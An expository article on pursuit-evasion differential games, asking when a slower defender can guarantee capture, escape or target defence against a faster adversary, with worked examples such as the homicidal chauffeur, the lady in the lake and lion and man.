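# Whether a slower defender can guarantee safety against a more capable adversary

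## The question, the players and the basic terms

Pursuit-evasion games are mathematical models of a contest between two moving sides with opposite aims. In the simplest case, one player, the pursuer, tries to catch the other, the evader. *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (Weintraub, Pachter and Garcia, 2020) lists surveillance, navigation, combat and the study of animal behaviour among the uses. Such games can settle whether a defender, the side that wants safety, can guarantee it when the adversary, the opposing side, is faster. The same question arises with skill in place of speed when a person or a weak AI model has to oversee a stronger model.

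On an open field, a slower defender cannot guarantee safety against a faster pursuer, as one would expect. The pursuer gains ground every second, and the defender cannot regain it. The proof takes only a few lines, but it also assumes that there are no obstacles, that the pursuer turns as sharply as the defender, that there is one of each, and that each can see the other. It covers only one of the jobs a defender might have.

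### Three tasks for a defender

Sometimes the defender is the one running away, and it is safe if a faster pursuer never gets close enough to catch it. Sometimes the defender protects something fixed, such as a harbour, from a faster attacker. It then only has to meet the attacker somewhere on the way, so a good starting position can make up for a lack of speed. A guard whose reach already covers the whole target can even stand still, however fast the attacker is. In other cases the defender is the pursuer, and has to keep a faster evader inside a region or within sight.

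Even on the same open plane, a slower guard can at least sometimes succeed, but a lone slower pursuer fails at containment wherever it starts. *Prying Pedestrian Surveillance-Evasion* (2024) deals with a pursuer who tries to keep an evader within a detection range ρ. A faster pursuer can do this forever. Against a slower one, the evader escapes by holding its course, which takes at most 2ρ divided by the difference in speed. The longest case starts with the pursuer a distance ρ ahead and moving the same way, so the evader must first draw level and then pull ahead by ρ. With a range of 100 metres, an evader at 10 metres per second and a pursuer at 8, that takes 100 seconds. *Minimum-Time Escape from the Conic Field of View of a Reeds-Shepp Pursuer* (2026) similarly shows that a car-like pursuer that can reverse, but sees only a cone in front of it, cannot hold a faster evader in view from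 any starting position.

### Terms

The state of a game is the set of numbers that fully describes the game at a given moment. For two players on a plane who can turn at will, it consists of their four coordinates. A strategy is a rule that picks a player's next move from the state, or from everything the opponent has done so far, but never from what the opponent is about to do. Perfect information means that both players know the state exactly and without delay. They usually do not know the move the opponent is making at that instant, an important limit that *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games* (Bernhard, 2015) includes in its definition.

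Simple motion is movement at bounded speed in which direction can change instantly. The capture radius, r, is the distance within which a pursuer counts as having caught an evader; if r is zero, they must be at the same point. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Pursuit game* gives coming within a set distance of the evader as a typical aim for the pursuer, and distinguishes between doing so as soon as possible and doing so by a deadline.

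### Guarantees and success rates

Rufus Isaacs, the mathematician who founded this theory, sketched its basic ideas in November 1951 in *Games of Pursuit*, a first paper for the RAND Corporation, according to Breitner's *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games* (2003). At the time, RAND worked mostly on military problems for the US Air Force. Isaacs recalls in MacTutor's online biography, *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, that the staff would propose a rule for steering a missile at an aircraft, then think of something the aircraft could do to make the missile miss. The next rule would have the same problem. Isaacs came to see that nobody could determine the best pursuit without also asking what the best evasion was.

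In the strict sense, a guarantee is a strategy that succeeds against every strategy open to the adversary, under stated assumptions. A success rate is the share of attempts that worked against the opponents actually faced. Suppose an interceptor stops 99 of 100 test targets, and the hundredth escapes by a manoeuvre that always works. An opponent who learns of the manoeuvre will use it every time, and the success rate will fall from 99 per cent to zero without any change in the interceptor.

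A high average can still be a sensible goal. In *Multi-Attacker Single-Defender Target Defense in Conical Environments* (2025), one defender guards a wedge-shaped area against attackers who arrive one after another, and it cannot detect them until they reach the edge of a sensing zone. The defender aims to maximise the expected fraction of attackers it captures. It can achieve that maximum without being guaranteed to capture the next attacker.

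A proof of a guarantee must cover the unlimited ways in which an opponent might react. Bernhard gives a lemma, due to Leonard Berkovitz, that simplifies this. Once the defender has settled on a strategy, an adversary who reacts as the game unfolds can do no better than one who follows the best course planned in advance, because the defender's replies follow a known rule and the adversary can work them out beforehand. It is therefore enough to test the strategy against every path the adversary could take, and a proof can often cover all of them at once by bounding the worst the adversary could do at each moment.

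### Who wins, and by how much

Isaacs separated two questions about any such contest: whether the pursuer catches the evader at all, which he called the game of kind, and by how much one side wins, which he called the game of degree and which is usually measured by the time until capture.

The solution to the game of kind divides the states into a winning region for each player. *Deception in Reach-Avoid Game with Unknown Heterogeneous Attackers Speed Information* (2026) defines a player's winning region as all the states from which that player can guarantee a win, whatever the other side does. The barrier is the surface that separates the two regions. Bernhard describes it as semipermeable, meaning that at any point on it, each player can stop the state from crossing into the opponent's region.

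Bernhard reports that mathematicians have proved that the two regions fill the whole map for classes of pursuit game that cover essentially all cases of interest. In these games, either the pursuer can force capture or the evader can force escape from any starting state, so there are no positions where neither side has a guarantee and the outcome depends on who plays better on the day. If the players have perfect information and the defender has no guarantee, then the adversary has one.

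### The baseline on an open plane

Take a slower evader, here the defender, at distance d from a faster pursuer on an unbounded plane, with simple motion on both sides. The pursuer can always catch it, and under best play on both sides the chase lasts

(d − r) / (adversary's speed − defender's speed).

To prove the formula, first suppose the pursuer always heads straight for the evader at top speed. The evader can do no better than run directly away, so the distance between them shrinks at least as fast as the difference between their top speeds. Capture therefore comes no later than the formula gives. Now suppose the evader runs at top speed in a straight line away from the pursuer's starting point. Whatever route the pursuer takes, it must cover the original gap, minus its reach, plus the distance the evader has run. Capture therefore comes no earlier than the formula gives. Weintraub and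 colleagues give the same value for the case in which r is zero.

With d = 100 metres, r = 0 and speeds of 10 and 8 metres per second, the chase lasts 50 seconds. The pursuer runs 500 metres and the evader 400. At 9.9 metres per second, the evader would last 1,000 seconds, nearly 17 minutes. It would have to match the pursuer's speed to avoid capture for ever. A slower evader can therefore improve its result in the game of degree without limit by increasing its speed towards the pursuer's, but the result of the game of kind stays the same. The guaranteed delay is useful if help is on the way. One of the problems in Isaacs's 1951 paper, according to MacTutor, has a pedestrian in a large parking lot whose only hope is to hold out until rescue.

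### What the slower player can reach first

The slower evader also has some say over where the chase ends. Its dominance region is the set of points that it can reach before its opponent by a straight path. Let ν be the speed ratio, the defender's top speed divided by the adversary's, so that ν is below 1 for a slower defender. Put the faster player at the origin and the slower one at distance d along the x-axis. The slower player gets to a point (x, y) no later than the faster one if its distance from the point is at most ν times the faster player's distance:

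√((x − d)² + y²) ≤ ν √(x² + y²).

Squaring both sides and collecting terms gives

(x − d/(1 − ν²))² + y² ≤ (νd/(1 − ν²))².

This is a disc centred on the line through the two players, at distance d/(1 − ν²) from the faster one, with radius νd/(1 − ν²). Its boundary is the Apollonius circle, which geometers had known for about two thousand years before Isaacs used it.

For ν = 0.5 and players 3 units apart, the centre is 3/0.75 = 4 units from the faster player and the radius is 1.5/0.75 = 2. The slower player stands 1 unit from the centre, on the side nearer the faster player. Along the line through both players, the disc runs from 2 to 6 units away from the faster one. The players would reach either end at the same time, since the slower one travels 1 unit to the near end while the faster one travels 2, and the distances to the far end are 3 and 6. A chase in a straight line would finish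 at the far end. In the earlier example, with d = 100 metres and ν = 0.8, the far edge of the disc lies 500 metres from the pursuer's start.

If there is a refuge inside the disc, the evader wins instead of the pursuer. It can run straight to the refuge, and the pursuer cannot cut it off because every point on the way is also inside the disc. In the 3-unit example, a refuge 2 units directly behind the evader is 5 units from the pursuer. The ratio of these distances is 0.4, which is below ν, so the evader gets there safely. A refuge 4 units behind the evader is 7 from the pursuer. That ratio is 0.57, which is above ν, so the straight run fails.

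Could the evader succeed by a less direct route when a straight run fails? For a long time, authors said that capture would happen inside the original disc but gave no pursuit strategy that ensured it. Dorothy, Maity and colleagues (2021) point out in *One Apollonius Circle is Enough for Many Pursuit-Evasion Games* that ensuring this is easy only if the pursuer knows the evader's path, or its move at each instant, which perfect information does not include. A pursuer that runs at the evader's current position will catch it, but possibly outside the disc, and so perhaps too late to protect a target just beyond the edge.

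The second example shows how a sensible strategy can fall short of a guarantee. An evader can head for a target on the left or one on the right, and the faster pursuer always covers whichever is in more danger. This works if the evader heads for either target. But if the evader runs straight up between them, the pursuer switches back and forth and wastes much of its speed moving sideways. If ν is above about 0.786, the gap between the players grows until the disc touches a target and the evader can win. Testing the pursuer only against evaders that head for a target would not reveal this weakness.

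Dorothy and colleagues then give a strategy that does carry a guarantee. They draw a fixed circle larger than the original disc by a small margin δ, and steer the pursuer in a blend of two directions, towards the evader and in the direction the current disc's centre has drifted. They show that a measure of how much room the current disc has inside the fixed circle never falls, whatever the evader does. The disc therefore stays inside the circle, and it shrinks to nothing in finite time. In the 3-unit example with δ = 0.1, their bound on the capture time is about 38 time units if the pursuer covers one unit of distance per unit of time. They call the bound conservative, and a straight chase would take 6. Since δ can be arbitrarily small, a slower evader can choose to be captured at any point of the original disc, but essentially nowhere outside it.

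### What the baseline takes for granted

All of this holds for one pursuer and one evader on empty ground, but not when the assumptions change. *Dominance Regions of Pursuit-evasion Games in Non-anticipative Information Patterns* (2025) shows that when an obstacle forces the pursuer to go round a corner to reach some points, the matching part of the boundary changes from a circle to a Cartesian oval. In the car-and-pedestrian game, where the faster player cannot turn sharply, the barrier leaves a region to the evader in *Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game* (2025). Dorothy and colleagues note that the Apollonius circle no longer marks the dominance region accurately when the capture radius is above zero.

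Having more players matters most to a slower side that wants to catch or contain a faster opponent. In the 3-unit example, the disc spans an angle of 60 degrees as seen from the faster player's position. If the faster player is the evader and keeps to a fixed heading within that angle, the slower one can intercept it. The angle depends only on the speed ratio, and *Cooperative Pursuit with Multi-Pursuer and One Faster Free-moving Evader* (2020) uses it to measure what each pursuer contributes. At ν = 0.5, a lone pursuer leaves five-sixths of the directions open, so other pursuers have to cover them.

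The last assumption is that each player knows the opponent's speed. The formula for the disc contains ν, so a player who misjudges that speed also gets the disc wrong. Dorothy and colleagues show that underestimating the evader's speed is worse for a faster pursuer than overestimating it. A pursuer that overestimates the speed can still guarantee capture, though within a larger area than necessary, while one that underestimates it may fail to catch the evader at all.

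## When a slower evader can avoid a faster pursuer for ever

On an open plane, a faster pursuer is guaranteed to catch an evader only if it also turns well. Isaacs's best-known example is the homicidal chauffeur game, in which a driver tries to run over a pedestrian in an unbounded, empty car park. The car is faster, but it moves at a fixed speed and has a minimum turning radius. The pedestrian, here the defender, can change direction instantly. LaValle (2020), in *Differential Game Theory*, compares the pedestrian to a bullfighter facing a charging bull.

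We choose units so that the car has speed 1 and turning radius 1. The game then depends on two numbers, the pedestrian's speed ν < 1 and the capture radius r.

### The pedestrian's sidestep

Suppose the car is heading straight for the pedestrian, who waits until it is a distance ν away and then runs at right angles to its path. The driver's best reply is to turn towards the pedestrian as sharply as possible, because a gentler turn would move the car less far sideways in the same time. After a time t, the car has moved forward by sin t and sideways by 1 − cos t. The pedestrian has moved sideways by νt and is still a distance ν ahead of the point where the car began to turn.

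The square of the distance between them changes at the rate 2(sin t − ν)(1 − νt). As long as νt is below 1, the distance shrinks until sin t = ν and then grows. The car is therefore nearest when the two are level, at t = arcsin ν. By then the pedestrian has moved sideways by ν·arcsin ν and the car by 1 − √(1 − ν²), which leaves a gap of

ν·arcsin ν + √(1 − ν²) − 1.

If r is smaller than this, the car misses and has to come round for another attempt, which the pedestrian can avoid in the same way.

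### Why a larger capture radius makes capture certain

The sidestep fails if r is larger than the gap, but some other dodge might still work. To rule that out, Isaacs's method works backwards from the moment of contact. If the pedestrian is on the edge of the capture circle, at an angle φ from the car's heading, the car closes in along the line between them at a speed of cos φ, and the pedestrian can retreat along it at ν. Steering makes no difference at that instant, because it changes the car's heading but not its distance from the pedestrian. The driver can force contact only where cos φ is greater than ν, on an arc at the front of the circle that *Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game* calls the usable part. At the ends of this arc the car only grazes the pedestrian. The barrier consists of the positions that lead to a graze when both sides play their best.

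*The Homicidal Chauffeur and Other Games* works out the shape of the barrier as it would appear on a radar screen fixed to the car. The area just ahead of the car is dangerous for the pedestrian. The areas around the two points one turning radius to the car's left and right are safe, because the car can circle these points but cannot turn sharply enough to reach them. The driver tries to move the pedestrian's dot towards the danger area, while the pedestrian tries to move it towards a safe one.

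On the right-hand side, the barrier is the curve that the end of a string draws as it unwinds from a circle of radius ν around the safe point. *The Surveillance-Evasion Game of Degree* credits this construction to Isaacs. At the graze, the free part of the string has length √(1 − ν²) − r. By the time the string lies straight across the screen, a further ν·arcsin ν has come off the circle, and its end is as close as it will get to the line directly ahead of the car. To reach that line it needs a length of 1, so the curve gets there only if

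√(1 − ν²) − r + ν·arcsin ν ≥ 1.

If it does, it meets its mirror image from the left, and the two curves close off a small area in front of the car. A pedestrian who starts outside this area can stay out of it for ever. If the string is too short, the curves never meet, and the driver can catch the pedestrian from any starting position. Capture is therefore certain when

r > ν·arcsin ν + √(1 − ν²) − 1,

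and the right-hand side is exactly the gap that the sidestep leaves.

Even then, the driver may first have to turn away from a pedestrian who is close beside the car, to get enough room to come back. Finding the fastest capture from every position is much harder than finding the threshold. Weintraub and colleagues describe a doctoral thesis by Merz as the definitive work on it.

### How much the pedestrian gains from turning

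The threshold is about 0.005 for ν = 0.1, 0.128 for ν = 0.5 and 0.444 for ν = 0.9. The last figure is slightly outside the formula's range, because the calculation requires ν·arcsin ν < 1, which holds only up to about ν = 0.897. *A cooperative Homicidal Chauffeur game*, by Bopardikar, Bullo and Hespanha, states the condition only for capture radii of up to 0.4 turning radii.

For small ν the threshold is close to ν²/2, so halving the pedestrian's speed cuts the threshold to about a quarter. With a turning radius of 20 metres, a car can always catch a pedestrian moving at a tenth of its speed if its reach is more than 10 centimetres, which is true of any real car. A pedestrian moving at half the car's speed can always avoid it if its reach is no more than 2.56 metres.

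If this car travels at 10 metres per second and the pedestrian at 5, the sidestep begins when the car is 10 metres away. They draw level about 1.05 seconds later, when the pedestrian has run 5.24 metres to the side and the car has moved 2.68 metres the same way. Running earlier would give the driver more time to correct, and running later would leave the pedestrian too little time to get clear.

The pedestrian's guarantee still depends on the starting position. If the car has a reach of 1 metre, the closed-off area extends about 2.2 metres from the car's centre in the direction of travel. A pedestrian who starts inside this area cannot escape. The driver's calculations also require the pedestrian's true speed, which the pedestrian may try to hide.

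### When both sides have a turning circle

In the game of two cars, the evader also has a minimum turning radius. Manoeuvrability in this game is usually measured by sideways acceleration, which is v²/R for a car with speed v and minimum turning radius R. Cockayne proved in 1967 that the pursuer can catch the evader from every starting position if and only if the pursuer is faster and has at least as much sideways acceleration. The theorem assumes constant speeds and perfect information about positions and headings (Hayoun and Shima, 2017, *Necessary Conditions for “Hit-to-Kill” in Missile Interception Engagements*). Capture means an exact hit, with r = 0, so the result interests designers of interceptors that must strike their target directly.

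A simple argument by Isaacs, recounted in *Interception in differential pursuit/evasion games* (Morgan, 2011), covers part of this. A faster pursuer that can turn at least as tightly as the evader can drive to where the evader started and then follow its track. But Cockayne's condition also allows the pursuer to have a larger turning circle than the evader. An evader at 100 metres per second with a turning radius of 1 kilometre has the same sideways acceleration, 10 metres per second squared, as a pursuer at 200 metres per second with a turning radius of 4 kilometres. The pursuer cannot follow the evader's tightest turns, but the theorem still guarantees that it can hit the evader.

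Rublein, who extended the theorem to three dimensions, used a method similar to Cockayne's. The pursuer first manoeuvres until its speed across the line of sight equals the evader's. If it keeps these speeds equal, the line of sight never changes direction, and the two can only get closer along it. Let β be the angle between each player's heading and the line of sight, with P for the pursuer and E for the evader. The pursuer needs

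v_P · sin β_P = v_E · sin β_E.

When the evader turns, the pursuer has to turn as well to keep the two sides equal. Differentiating gives the sideways acceleration a_P that it needs in reply to the evader's a_E:

a_P · cos β_P = a_E · cos β_E.

Because the pursuer is faster, it points more nearly along the line of sight, so cos β_P is larger in magnitude than cos β_E. The pursuer therefore never needs more sideways acceleration than the evader uses. The distance between them shrinks at least as fast as the difference in their speeds, so the pursuer eventually hits the evader.

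An evader with more sideways acceleration than its pursuer can use something like the pedestrian's sidestep. It moves along the line of sight until the pursuer is close, then turns hard. In the short time left, it shifts further sideways than the pursuer can, and any gap is enough to escape a pursuer that needs an exact hit. The pedestrian has unlimited sideways acceleration, so no car satisfies Cockayne's condition, and the chauffeur needs a capture radius above zero at every value of ν.

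### Why agility cannot make a slower evader safe from every start

Borówko and Rzymowski (1984), in *On the Game of Two Cars*, found that the evader can escape from every starting position exactly when it is faster than the pursuer and has at least as much sideways acceleration, or has the same speed and turns more sharply. Together with Cockayne's theorem, this gives the following outcomes for exact hits.

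| Speed | Turning | Who has a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuer faster | Pursuer has at least as much sideways acceleration | Pursuer, from every start |
| Pursuer faster | Evader has more sideways acceleration | Depends on the start |
| Equal | Evader turns more sharply | Evader, from every start |
| Equal | Evader turns no more sharply | Depends on the start |
| Evader faster | Evader has at least as much sideways acceleration | Evader, from every start |
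| Evader faster | Pursuer has more sideways acceleration | Depends on the start |

A slower evader with a turning circle, however small, can be caught from at least one starting position. Borówko and Rzymowski prove this with a position in which the evader is moving at right angles to the line of sight, and the pursuer is close by, with its speed across that line already equal to the evader's. When the evader turns, at first it changes mainly its speed along the line. The pursuer can therefore keep matching the evader's speed across the line for a short time, which is long enough to catch the evader if the pursuer starts close enough.

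Tight turning can help a slower adversary in the same way. In *On the Suicidal Pedestrian Differential Game*, Exarchos, Tsiotras and Pachter (2015) reverse the chauffeur's game. The pursuer can turn at will, and the evader is at least as fast but has a minimum turning radius. Some starting positions lead to capture even when the pursuer is slower. They suggest using the barrier between these positions and the safe ones in shipping and air traffic control, to work out how much room a vessel needs to avoid a collision even if the other one is trying to cause it.

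### A rower and a runner on the shore

A slower evader can also win when the pursuer is restricted in where it can go. In a puzzle that Martin Gardner published in *Scientific American* in 1965, a woman is on a circular lake and a man on the shore wants to catch her when she lands. He runs faster than she can row or swim, but he cannot enter the water, and she can outrun him on land. Von Moll and Pachter (2024), in *Complete Solution of the Lady in the Lake Scenario*, treat the puzzle as a pursuit game in which she tries to land as far from him as possible.

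Let the lake have radius 1 and let the runner be k times as fast as the rower, so that ν = 1/k. If the rower starts at the centre and rows directly away from the runner, she covers a distance of 1 while he has to run half the circumference, which is π. She escapes if k is less than π, about 3.14.

She can do better by first using the middle of the lake. At a distance of less than 1/k from the centre, she can go round the centre in less time than he needs to go round the lake. She can therefore keep circling until he is exactly opposite, whichever way he runs. From there she rows straight to the nearest shore, a distance of just over 1 − 1/k, and he again has to run π. She lands first if

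k(1 − 1/k) < π, or k < π + 1,

which is about 4.14. When the runner is four times as fast, on a lake with a radius of 100 metres, her circle must have a radius between 21.5 and 25 metres. In a smaller circle she would begin her dash too far from the shore, and in a larger one he could keep up with her.

The straight line to the nearest shore is the shortest, but not the best. Suppose that she is 1/k from the centre, with the runner opposite and running anticlockwise. If she leaves along the tangent to her circle, also anticlockwise, she rows √(1 − 1/k²) and lands further round the lake by an angle of arccos(1/k). He has to cover this extra angle too, and she wins if

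√(k² − 1) < π + arccos(1/k).

The two sides are equal at k ≈ 4.603, which corresponds to Von Moll and Pachter's critical speed ratio of 0.21723. On the 100-metre lake, suppose she rows at 1 metre per second and he runs at 4.5. If she takes the shortest line, she needs 77.8 seconds and he needs 69.8, so he catches her. If she takes the tangent, she needs 97.5 seconds and he needs 99.7, so she escapes.

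He gains nothing by turning back. If he turns at once, she takes the mirror-image tangent. If he turns later, he has already covered part of his original route, and the way back is longer.

Von Moll and Pachter also work out how quickly she can get into position. Starting from the centre, she should keep the runner exactly opposite as she moves outwards. This takes as long as he needs to run a quarter of the way round, about 35 seconds in the example. To do this perfectly, she has to know which way he is running at each instant, and he could try to mislead her by changing direction repeatedly. But he would then make little progress round the lake, so she could head straight outwards and arrive sooner.

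Below the critical value of k, her guarantee holds wherever she starts on the water, unlike the pedestrian's. If her position is bad, she can return to the middle, where he cannot follow. Above the critical value, the outcome depends on where they both start. Even a runner ten times as fast will lose if she starts a metre from the shore and he starts on the far side of the lake.

The round shape of the lake is essential. *Escaping a Polygon* (2020) shows that on a straight shore the critical ratio is 1, because a runner at least as fast as the rower can stay level with her once he has drawn level. She can beat a faster runner there only if she starts with a lead. If θ is the angle at the runner's position between the shore and the line to the rower, she escapes when he is less than 1/sin θ times as fast as she is. If she is 30 metres out and he is 40 metres along the shore from her nearest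 landing point, this limit is 5/3. On the round lake she can create a lead, because she can cut across the middle while he has to go round.

### Equal speeds in a closed arena

On an open plane, an evader as fast as its pursuer can run away in a straight line for ever, but in a closed arena that line eventually ends at the wall. In the lion and man problem, a lion chases a man in a circular arena. Both are points with the same top speed, and the lion wins only if it reaches the man's exact position. *Lion and Man* (Bollobás, Leader and Walters, 2009) traces the problem back to at least the 1930s.

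For years the accepted answer was that the lion wins by staying on the radius from the centre to the man. If the lion starts at the centre and the man runs along the wall, the lion catches him after he has run a quarter of the circumference. The lion's path is a semicircle with half the radius of the arena. The rower also follows a semicircle on her way out from the centre, but she stays on the opposite side of the centre from the runner.

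In 1952 Besicovitch found that the mistake was to assume the man should stay at the wall. In his solution, the man runs in a series of straight steps. He starts each step at right angles to the line through the centre and his own position, and runs on the side where the lion is not. After running a distance t, he is t away from the line. The lion began on the line or beyond it, but not where the man began, so it must travel more than t to reach him and cannot catch him during the step.

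The man must also stay inside the arena. If he is at a distance ρ from the centre and takes a step of length t at right angles to the radius, Pythagoras's theorem gives his new distance as √(ρ² + t²). How far out he gets therefore depends on the sum of the squares of his step lengths, while how long he survives depends on the sum of the lengths. Besicovitch chose steps in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of these lengths grows without limit, but the sum of their squares never exceeds π²/6, about 1.645. In an arena with a radius of 100 metres, a man who starts 50 metres from the centre and takes steps of 60, 30, 20, 15 metres and so on never gets more than about 92 metres from the centre. He can run for ever, and the argument works for any two distinct starting points.

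Nobody could actually do this. At 10 metres per second, the man in this example would have taken nearly ten million steps after 100 seconds, and his next step would be about six thousandths of a millimetre long. He escapes only because the example assumes that he can steer with unlimited precision and that the lion has no reach.

Bollobás and colleagues also show that when players can react without delay, both can have a winning strategy. They construct spaces in which the lion has a strategy that guarantees he catches the man by a fixed time, and the man has one that guarantees he survives for ever. Both guarantees can hold because each strategy depends on the other player's movements up to that very instant, and there may be no pair of paths on which both players are following their strategies. This cannot happen in the circular arena. Besicovitch's man commits himself to a whole step before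 he takes it, so any strategy for the lion can be played against his, and the lion has no winning strategy there.

Any positive capture radius reverses the result. *Lion and man in non-metric spaces* (2017) notes that the lion can get as close to the man as it likes, although it never reaches him. A lion with a reach of r can therefore catch him, and it can do so by running straight at him. The distance between them never grows, and it shrinks whenever the man runs in any direction other than directly away. To keep the distance above r for ever, he would have to run almost directly away from the lion for longer and longer periods. Both would then be moving in nearly straight lines, and the wall would stop them. *Lion and Man Game in Compact Spaces* (2016) cites a general theorem by Alexander and colleagues that covers the circular arena and many other closed spaces.

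Bollobás and colleagues report Croft's proof that the lion can also catch the man, even with no reach, if there is a fixed bound on how sharply the man's path may curve. Oddly, the lion does not do this by staying on the same radius as the man.

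## When a slower defender can keep a faster attacker from a fixed target

A slower defender can keep a faster attacker out of a harbour or building if the defender gets to the right place in time, because the attacker eventually has to come to a place the defender knows in advance. On an open plane, the attacker can stay away from the defender for as long as it likes.

The defender needs some reach, meaning it can stop the attacker from a distance. *The Complete Differential Game of Active Target Defense* (2020) deals with a missile that chases a slower aircraft while a defender tries to intercept the missile. If the defender is slower than the missile and has to hit it exactly, the missile always gets to the aircraft, wherever the three start. With a fixed target, a slower defender with no reach could at best protect a single point by staying on it.

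### A race to a single point

In *Defending a Static Target Point with a Slow Defender* (2023), Das, Dorothy and colleagues study a game with one attacker, one defender and a single target point. Both players have simple motion and perfect information. The attacker's speed is 1 and the defender's is ν. The attacker wins if it reaches the target without coming within the capture radius r of the defender. The defender wins if it gets within r of the target first, because it can then stop and cover the target for good.

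Let D be the defender's distance from the target and A the attacker's. The defender has to travel D − r, and the attacker has to travel at least A. The defender can therefore win by running straight to the target if

D − r ≤ νA.

With ν = 0.5, r = 1 and D = 3, the defender has 2 units to cover, which takes it 4 units of time. The attacker covers 4 units of distance in that time, so the defender is sure to win if the attacker starts at least 4 units from the target. The defender does not need to watch which route the attacker takes, because no route to the target is shorter than a straight line.

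By the same formula, a defender can make up for lower speed by starting closer to the target. With half the speed (ν = 0.25), a defender that starts 2 units from the target instead of 3 still wins against any attacker that starts at least 4 units away. Reach also helps a slow defender. If the defender in the first example had no reach, the attacker would have to start at least 6 units away, instead of 4, for the defender to win.

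### Getting in the way

A defender that would lose the race to the target may still be able to get in the attacker's way. Whether it can depends on which points the defender can get within reach of no later than the attacker can arrive by a straight path. These are the points whose distance from the defender, minus r, is at most ν times their distance from the attacker. The edge of this region is a Cartesian oval, which becomes the Apollonius circle when r is zero.

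If the target is inside the oval, the defender wins the race to it. If the target is outside and the attacker's straight path to it never touches the oval, the attacker can run straight in. If the target is behind the oval, as seen from the attacker, the defender can reach the straight path in time, so the attacker has to go round.

The defender in the example starts 3 units east of the target. Suppose the attacker starts 3.5 units from the target, in a direction 30 degrees north of east. It needs 3.5 units of time to run straight to the target, and the defender needs 4 to cover the target. The defender can still stop the straight run by intercepting the attacker 1.5 units from the target. The attacker reaches that point after 2 units of time, and the defender can bring it within reach after about 1.7. A detour might still work for the attacker. If the attacker starts 3.5 units west of the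 target instead, the defender cannot intercept it in time, and the attacker wins.

Das and colleagues divide the play in these blocked positions into three phases. In the first, the players are apart and both run in straight lines. The second begins when the attacker comes to the edge of the defender's reach and starts to move around it. The defender then has to split its effort between staying in the way and getting closer to the target. In the last phase, one of them has a clear path and runs straight along it.

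The attacker can safely leave the edge of the defender's reach in a straight line if its speed directly away from the defender is at least ν, since the defender cannot follow faster than ν. Its heading must therefore be within arccos ν of the direction straight away from the defender, which is 60 degrees for ν = 0.5. If the defender is 3 units from the target and has a reach of 1, the attacker has to get about 137 degrees round the edge from the point directly behind the defender before the target comes within this angle.

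For a given position of the defender, the barrier is a closed curve round the target. The attacker can guarantee a win if it starts inside the curve, and the defender can if the attacker starts outside it. The attacker's winning region is therefore finite on a map of the attacker's starting positions. While the attacker is moving round the edge, two other numbers describe the game: the defender's distance from the target and the attacker's angle round the defender. In these variables the defender's winning region is finite, because the defender has to be close enough to the target to reach it before the attacker gets round.

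Most of the barrier in the example is an arc of the circle of radius 4 set by the race to the target. (Das and colleagues print the radius as D/ν, but their definition of the game gives (D − r)/ν, which includes the defender's reach.) The arc covers every direction more than 60 degrees from the defender's. In the remaining directions, the attacker has to start closer than 4 to win because it may have to detour. The exact shape of this part of the barrier depends on a conjecture that the players' paths have no sudden bend where the straight run meets the circling. Das and colleagues don't prove the conjecture, so the defender's guarantee is better established where the outcome depends on the race than where it depends on blocking.

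Their simulations do not show how much blocking helps the defender either. In one, a defender with ν = 0.75 and a reach of 1 starts 6 units from the target, and the attacker starts just behind it, 6.97 units from the target. They report that the defender loses if it runs straight to the target and wins if it blocks. But under the rules of the game the straight run also wins, because the defender has only 5 units to cover, which takes 6.67 units of time, and the attacker needs at least 6.97.

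### Holding out for ever

A defender whose reach covers the target can stop once it arrives there. If the target is too large for that, the defender has to keep the attacker out indefinitely, which is much harder. In *Defending a Target Area With a Slower Defender*, Fu and Liu (2022) describe what the attacker can do against a lone defender and find two situations in which the defender still wins.

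The attacker's main tactic is to circle the defender at exactly the capture radius. It uses part of its speed to match the defender's movement along the line between them, and the rest to move around the defender. Suppose the defender has speed 1 and the attacker 1.5. If the defender runs straight at the attacker, the attacker backs away at 1 and has √(1.5² − 1²), or about 1.12, left for moving sideways. The defender can slow the circling by running sideways too, but the attacker still gains on it by at least 0.5. So one slower defender cannot hold a long straight border on open ground. Rzymowski worked out the longest line that such a defender can guard when it can move anywhere on the plane.

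To circle the defender perfectly, the attacker must know the defender's heading at each instant, which the usual rules do not allow. Das and colleagues reply that the attacker is faster, so it can stay slightly outside the capture radius and correct its course as it goes.

Walls can stop the circling. In Fu and Liu's version, the target lies along the bottom of a strip with a wall on either side, and the attacker loses if it touches a wall. The defender pushes the attacker sideways towards a wall, but has to back up towards the target to stay in the way. The defender wins if the attacker reaches the wall before the defender has backed up all the way to the target. In the borderline case, the defender catches the attacker at the corner where the wall meets the target. In one example, the defender has speed 1 and a reach of 0.5, the attacker has speed 1.2, and the target is 8 units wide. To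 win, the defender has to start at least 2.5 units in front of the target.

The defender can also win without walls if the target is a small enough circle. The two players then end up going round the target for ever, with the defender on the inside. To complete each lap in the same time, they need circles whose radii are in the same ratio as their speeds. The defender always heads straight for the attacker, so the line between them is at right angles to the defender's own radius. Pythagoras's theorem then gives the attacker's distance from the centre as

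r / √(1 − ν²),

and the defender's as ν times this. With speeds of 1 and 1.5 and a reach of 2, the attacker circles at 2.68 from the centre and the defender at 1.79. Like the rower in the middle of her lake, the defender keeps up because it has a shorter way round. If the attacker turned inwards, it would come within reach.

The defender may still be unable to protect a circle of radius 2.68 from some starting positions, because the attacker may come closer to the centre before the two settle into their final circles. The target has to fit inside the attacker's closest approach. In Fu and Liu's example, the target has a radius of 1.17, and from one starting position a single defender can close off only 107 degrees of the area around it. Fu and Liu therefore add three more defenders, spaced evenly, to protect the whole circle.

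In that example, the defender would do better to stand still at the target's centre than to circle, because its reach of 2 is larger than the target's radius of 1.17 and it could cover the entire target from there. Das and colleagues designed their game around this possibility. Their defender never moves away from the target to push the attacker back, whereas Fu and Liu's sometimes does. Endless circling is useful when the defender cannot cover the target from any one spot.

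### Closing a gap from both sides

Two slower defenders can guard a gap that one cannot. In *An Isochron-Based Solution to the Target Defense Game Against a Faster Invader*, Fu and Liu (2021) solve the case in which an attacker must pass between two defenders to reach a target behind them, and a defender can stop the attacker only by touching it.

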